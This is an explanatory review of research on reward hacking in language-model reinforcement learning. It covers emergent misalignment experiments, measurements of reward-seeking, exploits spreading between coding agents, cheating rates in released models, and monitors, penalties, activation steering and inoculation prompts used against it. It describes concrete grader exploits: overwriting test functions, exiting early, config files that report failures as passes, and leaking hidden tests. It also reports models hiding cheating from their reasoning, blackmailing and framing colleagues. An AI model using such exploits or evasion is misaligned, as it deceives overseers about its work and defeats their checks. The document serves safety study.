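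With many environments, the outcome depends on what carries over from one to the next. If reward-seeking carries over well and task-specific skill hardly does, each new environment strengthens the same habit, while the ordinary skills have to be learned again. Reward-seeking then dominates above a critical number of environments, which grows as the initial z shrinks. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, which is the "scaling law" of the title. If the slope were one half, for instance, a policy with a hundredth of the initial probability would need ten times as many environments. Simulations with varied environments showed the same general pattern.

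The main prediction is therefore that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions, including that reward-seeking earns more on average and carries over at least as well as other skills. *Physics of RL* calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, especially the third. A model that knows how to program can presumably use that knowledge whether or not it is thinking about the grader.

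The post proposes tests but doesn't run them. A researcher would first fine-tune a language model so that reward-seeking is common enough to study and has a known skill gap in some environments. Training on one environment at a time would show whether the habit grows along the predicted S-shaped curve and how much of it carries over to others. Training on larger and larger sets of environments would show whether a weaker initial tendency is enough for the habit to develop when the tasks are more varied.

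Existing measurements bear on this only indirectly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version what its grader prefers and what some other authority, such as the user, prefers. They then tracked whose preferences each version followed, and reported an increase in reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find that increase. The toy model is consistent with either result, because the training runs may have differed in variety or in the initial value of z. It can't predict which result will occur until someone measures those quantities in real models.

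## What else models learn when exploits are rewarded

A model that learns to exploit its graders may learn only a set of tricks, such as ending the test process early, and use them wherever they apply. It may instead become reward-seeking and do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Or it may begin to do harm in settings unrelated to code. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated settings.

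Betley and colleagues (2025) first reported that a model trained by imitation to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws also gave harmful and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Experiments that reward exploits have produced conflicting results on whether this also happens in reinforcement learning.

### Four experiments

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about certain exploits by training it on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts that resemble ordinary training data. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own coding environments, which were vulnerable to those exploits. Once the model learned to use them, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept its developers'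 goals. The same thing happened when the researchers described the exploits in the prompt instead of using the documents.

Outsiders couldn't rerun this experiment because neither the model nor the environments are public. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), rebuilt it with open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were contest problems that the models could rarely solve honestly, and three exploits worked on all of them. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In others, the model had already been trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention the exploits.

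With the prompt, all four models learned to exploit the grader, but with the documents alone, only the Olmo models did. The researchers then measured how often the trained models misbehaved in six tests. In one, Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that can invent a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. In another, Monitor Disruption, it can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. The prompted runs in the table are among the most misaligned.

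| Model | Knowledge of exploits | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% | 4% and 10% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% | 9% and 15% |

Misconduct at these rates in Frame Colleague is serious but not broad. In the run that averaged 12.8% across six tests, the 65% rate on this one test accounts for 10.8 points of the average. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed in the prompted runs.

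Two fellows of MATS, a research training programme, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied software tasks with flawed graders, without any prior knowledge of the exploits. The models found the exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on one set of tasks it replaced the system's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success.

The habit carried over to some new environments. The trained models attempted exploits much more often than the originals on ImpossibleBench, on a chess task and on a task where a program could claim more processors than it was allowed. But their scores stayed near zero on the six tests from Anthropic's experiment, except for Kimi's on Monitor Disruption, which it sometimes failed even before the training.

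Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a very different result with a much simpler setup. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO for only 24 steps on 103 contest problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are wrong. The prompt described two exploits, ending the process early and hard-coding the answers. Models that learned the exploits came to use them almost every time and became clearly more misaligned, while models that never learned them showed no such change.

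| Experiment | Tasks | How the model knew of the exploits | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's coding environments | Documents or prompt | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Contest problems, three exploits | Documents or prompt | Inconsistent, mainly in two tests |
| MATS fellows | Varied software tasks, many exploits | Found them in training | Almost none |
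| Jose and Stastny | Contest problems, two exploits | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Clear |

The scores can't be compared between experiments. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges counted gibberish and confused answers as misaligned, so they switched to a strict judge that looks for clearly harmful intent. Jose and Stastny's score also includes a rating for behaviour that a judge finds merely "disappointing", which makes high values easier to reach.

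### Weighing the explanations

The three experiments other than MATS all found some misalignment with prompts alone, so synthetic documents can't be necessary for it. They may still contribute, since the MATS models had none and stayed well behaved outside coding.

Such documents can also make misalignment worse. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as an acceptable way for developers to find and repair flaws. The model adopted this view when questioned and defended it in debates, but after learning the exploits it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. Some of the increase came before any reinforcement learning, mostly in Monitor Disruption, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. UK AISI also found that documents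 alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that merely discussing a model's tendency to exploit rewards in training documents can raise or lower that tendency.

A narrower version of this explanation is that the model must understand its behaviour as cheating, which it can learn from documents or prompts. The MATS fellows tried to create this understanding midway through training by adding a prompt that described exploits as unsafe and a clear sign of a misaligned model. Rewards dropped briefly and recovered, and the misalignment scores did not change. However, the models were already in the habit of using exploits by then, so a warning from the first step might have had a different effect.

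Golechha and colleagues gave several models the same training and got different results, so the choice of model matters. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed in their prompted runs, which matches the MATS fellows' results. But both GPT-OSS and Kimi became misaligned when the fellows trained them to imitate insecure code. Earlier safety training might protect these two models in reinforcement learning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B was also a finished model when Jose and Stastny began training it.

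Model families also differ in how readily they generalize from the exploits they were trained on to new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on some exploits and tested on others. Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so without being asked.

The narrow training of Jose and Stastny caused clear misalignment and the varied training did not, which suggests that a greater variety of exploits makes misalignment less likely. One possible reason is that repeating one exploit teaches the model that it is a cheat, while many different exploits teach it separate skills. This explanation is guesswork after the fact, and Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied as those of the MATS fellows. The opposite effect is also plausible, because a model can memorise two or three exploits that succeed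 everywhere without reasoning about the grader, so more variety should produce a more general and perhaps more dangerous habit. Nobody has changed the variety of exploits while holding the model and everything else constant.

Too little training is a weak explanation for the absence of misalignment, at least in GPT-OSS. Jose and Stastny needed 24 steps to produce misalignment. In their runs with documents, it also stopped rising once nearly every program exploited the grader and almost no groups produced a gradient. Misalignment therefore depends on the number of updates that reinforce exploits rather than the total number of steps. A varied set of tasks should supply more of these updates, because the model has to learn more exploits. Too little training is harder to rule out for Kimi, because the MATS fellows had trouble training it and it learned fewer exploits.

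In a follow-up with Olmo 32B, UK AISI trained several runs with and without a KL penalty. All of them learned the exploits, but in runs with the penalty, the model's reasoning usually described an honest attempt at the problem, and the program that followed contained an exploit. The penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning, where the reference model would rarely write about cheating. If an exploit is simple enough to use without thinking about it, the policy can leave out the reasoning about cheating without losing reward.

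Models whose reasoning openly described the exploit had roughly three times the misalignment rate of those whose reasoning hid it, both without the KL penalty and when the researchers kept the penalty but also rewarded honest reasoning. A KL penalty might therefore reduce broad misalignment while making exploits harder to see. But this can't explain the MATS result. Those runs had no KL penalty and GPT-OSS described its cheating openly, so if the same pattern held, it should have been among the most misaligned models.

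The evidence suggests that whether rewarding exploits makes a model harmful elsewhere depends on the model and on what it has been told about the exploits. A model can exploit graders nearly all the time without becoming harmful in other settings, but it can also become harmful in them after a very short training run.

### Tricks or a pursuit of reward

The MATS fellows concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should do better on any task where the reward can be gamed, but theirs improved mainly on tasks that resembled their training. In a maze task, for example, the models could read the file that defined the reward. They gamed the reward the few times they found the file, but they rarely searched for it.

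Poor performance in a new environment could also mean that the model wanted the reward but was bad at finding a way to get it. The measurement by OpenAI and Apollo Research avoids this problem, because its synthetic documents tell the model what the grader likes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. The measurement has three steps:

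1. Train one copy of the model on synthetic documents which claim that graders prefer one way of writing Python lists, while users prefer another.
2. Train a second copy on documents that claim the reverse.
3. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks that mention neither preference, and count how often each uses the first style.

The result is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the users prefer it

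If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The result from a single copy would be ambiguous, because a model that believes graders like a style might assume that users like it too and adopt it for the users' sake.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user still leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

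The reported increase in reward-seeking was measured on four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training, and averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. It was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Preferences between the other authorities changed little.

The method also works for behaviour that matters more than coding style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its work without that tool. Some documents claimed that the grader rewards finished work and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others claimed the reverse.

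| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finished work | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed dishonesty would be. A test that a model recognises as a test of honesty would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI researchers who examined the same run found very few successful exploits in training and did not find the model generally malicious. A model can thus become reward-seeking without learning many exploits, and it can lie for a reward without being generally malicious.

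Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders, one based on GPT-OSS 120B and the other on Kimi K2.5. These are probably the models from the MATS experiment. The training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi.

The 86-point gap may not contradict the fellows' conclusion that GPT-OSS had learned only tricks, because the two tests differ. In the maze, the model had to discover what earned a reward, whereas in the other test it had already learned this from the synthetic documents. GPT-OSS may have learned to follow a grader's wishes when it knows them, but not to look for them. The difference between the two models also fits the fellows' observation that Kimi had adopted exploits less thoroughly.

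Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

### Exploits that pass between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's programs, so an exploit can spread to a model that was never rewarded for it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta measured this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained small open models on synthetic documents about the test software, then with 500 steps of GRPO on contest problems. Two of the resulting models served as sources of exploits. One usually added a configuration file that makes the test software report failures as passes, and the other usually ended the test process early.

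Another model then received several of a source's passing programs as examples and had to solve a different problem. The researchers counted an exploit only if the program contained a known trick, passed the flawed grader and failed a strict one. With ten examples, the share of programs with an exploit was:

| Model that saw the examples | Configuration file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
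| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The configuration file exploit probably spreads more easily because the file looks like a normal part of a test setup, while a command to exit has no obvious place in a solution. A low exploit rate can mean that a model refuses to use the exploit or that it doesn't understand it. A low rate on the first attempt also doesn't rule out exploits on later ones. When GPT-5.5 failed and saw the error messages, it then used an exploit in 24.9% of cases.

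The exploit can also continue to spread after the source has left, if each agent's passing programs become the examples for the next. Let x be the share of exploits among the passing programs, k the number of examples, θ the chance that an agent copies an exploit when exactly one example contains it, and u the chance that it solves a problem without such an example. If x is small, the chance of seeing one exploit is about kx, so a share kxθ of all attempts are new exploits. Honest solutions make up a share u. The new share among passing programs is therefore about

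x × kθ / u

and the exploit spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.6 for agents that solve 80% of the problems and 1.7 for agents that solve 30%. Exploits should therefore persist mainly on hard problems, where there are few honest solutions to dilute them.

Hu and colleagues found that honest programs usually displaced exploits across all problems taken together, but exploits persisted in several chains on hard problems. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early exit became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

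Exploits also spread to other models through plans. When the source model with the configuration file wrote plans for other models and revised them after each failure, Llama 3.3 70B produced an exploit on 40.9% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. The rates were zero or nearly zero when the planner had not learned exploits. In other tests, several models that assigned work to a team chose the exploiting agent more often than its untrained counterpart because its record of passed tests looked better.

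Copying an exploit in this way does not change the model's weights. The model is imitating a trick, which does not imply that it seeks reward or is misaligned more broadly. The behavior could become more lasting if developers collect the passing programs as training examples. In the Countdown-Code experiments, about 1% of examples containing exploits was enough for some models to start using them.

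### Exploit rates in released models

Released models also exploit graders, although their developers try to prevent it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

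The model cheated often enough to make its ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

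More recent models vary a great deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are the results for four models added in November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
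| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

The highest rate is 23 times the lowest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar spread among 13 older models, with rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no imitation training.

These rates depend on the test as well as the model, so they can't show whether a particular training method raises or lowers cheating. OpenAI's models had METR's highest rate in June and a rate of about 1% on Gray Swan's tasks in November, but the tasks and the definitions of cheating were different, so the two figures don't measure an improvement. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts and the task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

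Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration file in 84.9% of Hu and colleagues' tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied it in 3.8%. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show which difference in training caused such a gap.

Developers also change several things at once. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that tended to exploit its graders in early experiments. Its developers added training data in which the reasoning recognises and corrects such errors. They also removed leaked solutions from the coding environments and restricted network access. Then they had a separate agent search the environments for remaining exploits, and repeated the repairs until it found none. If the finished model seldom cheats, the cause could be any of these steps or something else.

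METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see and that OpenAI was willing to report it. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show much less misconduct, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

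## Monitors, penalties and prompts that counter exploits during training

Developers can fix known flaws in a grader, but the policy may find others. They can also add a monitor that judges whether each rollout contains an exploit, and then penalize or screen out the rollouts it flags. A *penalty* subtracts from a flagged rollout's reward. *Screening* removes the rollout from the update, so it affects neither the weights nor the group's mean reward.

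### The effect on a group's advantages

Suppose a group of eight programs contains one correct program, two exploits and five ordinary failures. The grader gives a reward of 1 to the correct program and both exploits, and the monitor flags only the two exploits.

| | Correct program | Each exploit | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Screening | +2.24 | No push | −0.45 |
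| Penalty of 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.88 | −1.46 | +0.21 |

Screening stops the update from reinforcing the exploits but does not penalize them, so their probability changes only through what they have in common with the other programs. A penalty of 1 cancels the reward for passing, so the update lowers the probability of the exploits as it does for any failure.

This works only if the group contains a correct program. If the other six programs all fail, a penalty of 1 leaves all eight rewards at zero, so every advantage is zero too. A penalty of 2 would give each exploit in that group an advantage of −1.73. The Reflection Team removes the correctness reward from flagged rollouts, which amounts to a penalty of 1, so this method also can't discourage exploits on tasks the policy never solves. Larger penalties can, but they do more damage when the monitor flags a legitimate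 program by mistake. They can also slightly reinforce ordinary failures, as the last row of the table shows.

### Three runs with each monitor

*Steering RL Training* also compared penalties with screening, using its setup with the replaceable test function. Training without a monitor in that setup had led to an exploit rate of about 79%. The researchers set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct program and trained three models in each setting.

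The researchers' perfect monitor used the results of the real LeetCode tests. With this monitor, the exploit rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. A developer who had those results could grade with the real tests instead, so these runs show the best that either method can do. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why.

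Some exploits persisted even with perfect screening because the monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests. A correct program that also replaced the test function stayed in the update with full reward, so training kept reinforcing the replacement.

Real monitors make mistakes. The researchers tested two, and also simulated less accurate ones by reversing some of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random.

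- **Probe.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. This one learned from answers with and without exploits, on problems kept out of training. It was right about 80% of the time during training. With a penalty, it left 0% exploits, and no run produced more than three. With screening, one of the three runs broke out, meaning that exploits came to outnumber correct programs.
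- **Simulated monitor with 90% accuracy.** With a penalty, the three runs averaged 15% exploits because one of them broke out.
- **Judge model.** Claude Haiku 4.5 read each answer and was right only about half the time during training. It caught 85–95% of the exploits, so it must have flagged at least about half of the harmless programs too. As a penalty it still gave some protection, but with screening, two of three runs broke out. Both versions cost the model much of what it would otherwise have learned about programming.

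Lost learning is expected with so many false alarms. If a monitor flags the only correct program in a group, a penalty either teaches the policy nothing from that program or pushes the policy away from it. Screening only discards the program, and at equal monitor accuracy the screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. But heavy screening is risky because when a monitor removes most of a batch, any exploits it misses make up a larger share of the rest, and they earn large advantages because correct programs are rare.

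These runs are too few to show that the probe works better than a monitor with 90% accuracy. Most runs either stayed close to zero or jumped to 40–60% exploits, so each run gives roughly a yes-or-no result. Even if the exploit took over in half of all runs with the probe penalty, three clean runs in a row would happen one time in eight. The difference between none of three runs and one of three could easily be chance. The runs do show that an imperfect monitor can sometimes prevent the exploit from taking over, but not how often.

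### Ten runs instead of three

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported less encouraging results from a follow-up in the same environment, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained ten models per setting for 400 steps, twice as long as before. With a plain penalty from a probe or a judge, most runs still ended in exploits. After training, the models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

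The earlier probe, however, was trained on examples of the exploit it was meant to catch, while the new one was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs in the same environment, it suppressed the exploit both in repeats of those runs and in seven new runs. Developers can collect such examples only after they have seen the exploit, so this kind of probe helps mainly against known problems.

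Accuracy measured before training predicted results poorly. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. The simulated monitors' errors were random, and in the experiments with faulty tests, random errors also did less harm than repeated ones. Four judge models scored about the same on a fixed set of answers, yet the policy solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

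Training against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, so developers need to keep checking its verdicts as training goes on.

Easier tasks reduced exploits even without a monitor. On the usual training set, where the untrained model solved about 20% of tasks, every unmonitored run ended in exploits. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, only six of ten runs did, and exploits became dominant about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easier runs to 800 steps changed little. These results are consistent with GRPO giving an exploit a smaller advantage when more of the responses in its group pass honestly.

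No method in the study removed the exploits without some loss of coding performance. The researchers therefore don't regard monitoring as a substitute for careful environment design. The *MiMo-V2.6* team repaired its environments and also kept auditing for exploits throughout training.

### How large a penalty has to be

The run that broke out with the 90% monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. Let c be the reward for passing, m the penalty, and q the share of exploits that the monitor catches. An exploit then earns, on average,

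c − q × m

more than a wrong program does. The exploit is worse than a wrong program only if m is greater than c/q.

In that run, c and m were both 3 and q was 0.9, so an exploit earned on average 0.3 more than an honest failure. On tasks the policy couldn't solve, that was enough to reinforce the exploit. The penalty would have had to exceed 3.33 to make exploits earn less than failures. *Steering RL Training* suggests 4, which would have put the average exploit 0.6 below a failure, but warns that a large penalty is more likely to harm coding performance through false alarms.

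The condition is less strict on easier tasks because honest attempts sometimes succeed. Wong and colleagues estimate that, at the time exploits usually took over, an exploit earned 0.8 on average with a 90% monitor and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Both figures include a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles. But GRPO compares programs only within a group, so the higher average for honest attempts doesn't discourage exploits on tasks where every honest attempt fails.

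Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested penalties of different sizes on Qwen3-8B. The model had three turns to solve a contest problem and could edit the tests in some tasks. A probe read the activations the model had already computed while writing, so it needed no second pass through the model, and gave each rollout a score s between 0 and 1. The reward was

R = (1 if the program passes the visible tests, otherwise 0) − λ × s

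With 16 runs of 120 steps at each setting, the results on held-out problems were:

| Weight λ | Exploits among passing programs | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

These figures fit the arithmetic of the penalty. When λ is 0.5, an exploit with a score of 1 earns 0.5, which is more than an honest failure earns. When λ is 1, the same exploit earns as much as an honest failure, and an exploit with any lower score earns more. Even so, longer training at that weight eventually reduced exploits to 0% in six runs. When λ is 10, an exploit with a score of 1 earns −9, but a correct program with a score of just 0.1 loses its entire reward. A penalty this strong therefore works only if the probe gives honest programs scores very close to zero.

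This probe was trained on similar tasks, which may be why it did better than the standard probe in the ten-run study. Its training labels also covered failed exploit attempts. On tasks with editable tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits ranked an attempted exploit above an honest answer to the same problem 13–65% of the time, compared with 96% or more for monitors trained on all attempts. A failed attempt earns no reward by itself, but an update that doesn't discourage failed attempts leaves the model inclined to keep trying exploits.

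The low exploit rates come with two caveats. The prompts told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so suppressing exploits here partly meant training the model to disregard an instruction. The penalty also did not fix the visible tests, which incorrect programs could still pass. Under strong penalties, 27–32% of attempts were honest programs that passed the visible tests, but only 16–17% were honest programs that also passed the hidden tests.

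### Using directions in the model's activations

*Representation engineering* looks for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, then measures or changes the activations along it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used it to alter the reward in the overwritten-tests setup. They wrote pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, with one sentence describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other describing the job done properly. The difference between the two sentences' activations, averaged across the pairs, gave a "shortcut" direction.

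During training, the software scores each rollout along this direction and converts the score into z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

r × (1 − α × S(z))

where S is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their reward. With α = 2, the setting used in the main experiments, a program one standard deviation above average has its reward multiplied by −0.46, so a full reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. GRPO then normalises the altered rewards as usual. Wu and Tang call the method Advantage Modification.

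The table gives the share of exploits after training:

| | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| Direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% | – |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% | – |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 15.1% | 18.1% |

Qwen3-4B also solved 20.1% of the test problems without access to the loophole, compared with 11.5% after training without an intervention. The method's main advantage is that it needs no labelled exploits, but it left far more exploits than the best penalties did in other studies. It beat the judge penalty by only seven to nine points.

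At α = 2, the formula makes the reward negative for every passing program with an above-average score, including correct ones. This made almost no difference in an environment without a loophole, even though differences in score mean little there. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, modified the activations of an already trained model, Qwen3.5-27B, as it ran, but not its weights. They found one of their activation directions by comparing reasoning passages in which the model chose an exploit with passages in which it declined to. They then capped activations along this direction, subtracting only the excess when a token's activation passed a threshold.

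On the contradictory tasks of ImpossibleBench, the unmodified model used an exploit 27% of the time. Capping lowered this to 3% or less without significantly changing how many of the original, solvable problems the model solved. The best result came from adding a direction, found by optimisation, at every token of the model's reasoning. The model then used no exploits on the test tasks and solved 82% of the solvable problems, up from 75%.

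A list of principles in the prompt did nearly as well, with an exploit rate of 2%. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect in very long sessions, which would be a reason to change the activations instead. They tested only one model, mainly on one set of coding tasks, and used a language model to label the exploits.

Their method can limit the damage after training but doesn't stop training from reinforcing exploits. The closest test of preventing this reinforcement is in the second row of Wu and Tang's table, where they removed the shortcut direction while the policy generated its rollouts. This was the least effective intervention they tried, so good results on a finished model may not carry over to training.

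### Prompts that permit the exploit

With *inoculation prompting*, developers let the policy use the exploit during training but try to limit what it learns from doing so. They add text to the training prompt that permits or even requests the exploit, then leave that text out when they test or release the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* illustrates the idea with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model uses capitals but answers in English. The suggested explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

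The policy gradient suggests roughly why inoculation could work. If a single weight sets the log-odds of an exploit, the slope of the exploit's log-probability with respect to that weight is one minus the exploit's probability. With the same advantage, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% therefore moves the weight about ten times as far as one that the prompt has already made 90% likely. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), inoculation also ties the bad behaviour to prompts outside normal use.

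*Steering RL Training* tried several such prompts on the replaced test function. One said the model's only objective was to pass the tests. Another said the task was part of a search for flaws in the environment, so the model should exploit any it found. Some versions also explained the loophole. After training, the researchers removed the prompt and counted exploits.

The results varied widely, again with three runs per prompt. Some models rarely used the exploit once the prompt was removed, while others had learned it almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass the tests with an explanation of the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. A developer must know about the loophole to explain it, and could then usually fix the grader instead.

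Khalifa and colleagues had much clearer success with inoculation on the arithmetic puzzles of Countdown-Code. Two models exploited the test in nearly every training rollout, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the inoculation prompt. The models, tasks and prompts all differed from those in the other study, so we can't tell which difference made inoculation work. Researchers at Anthropic warn that choosing a prompt in advance is difficult. Prompts that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour tend to protect better, but the relationship is noisy. In some of their experiments, the protection also weakened with longer training.

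Inoculation became prominent through a result about broader misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it in their production coding environments. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, by one of the technique's developers, it prevented the broader misalignment that otherwise followed from learning exploits. *Steering RL Training* did not measure this effect, so its mixed results don't contradict the finding.

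One study measured the exploit rate, which is how often the model still cheats on coding tasks after the prompt is removed, and the other tested for misalignment, meaning harmful behavior in other settings. A model can keep replacing test functions and remain harmless elsewhere if training has taught it that replacing them was allowed. Inoculation could therefore prevent misalignment without removing the exploit, and a developer who wants working programs would still need a better grader or a monitor.

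Developers can go beyond permitting exploits and request them. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that the run was meant to find weaknesses in the environments, asked it to exploit them whenever it could, and described this as helpful and aligned behaviour. Such a prompt is meant to change what the exploit means, since a model that follows it is doing what its developers asked.

The MATS fellows' prompt forbidding exploits, added midway through training, was the reverse of inoculation. The grader still rewarded exploits, so the model had to disobey to earn the reward, and the fellows wanted to know whether this would teach it to misbehave more widely. The model didn't misbehave more widely, but exploits soon returned. After about 50 steps, it even used slightly more of them on ImpossibleBench, and it never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts the fellows read.

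The written principles that Meek and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B were also a prohibition, but they worked much better. That model was no longer in training, so it was not being rewarded for violating them.
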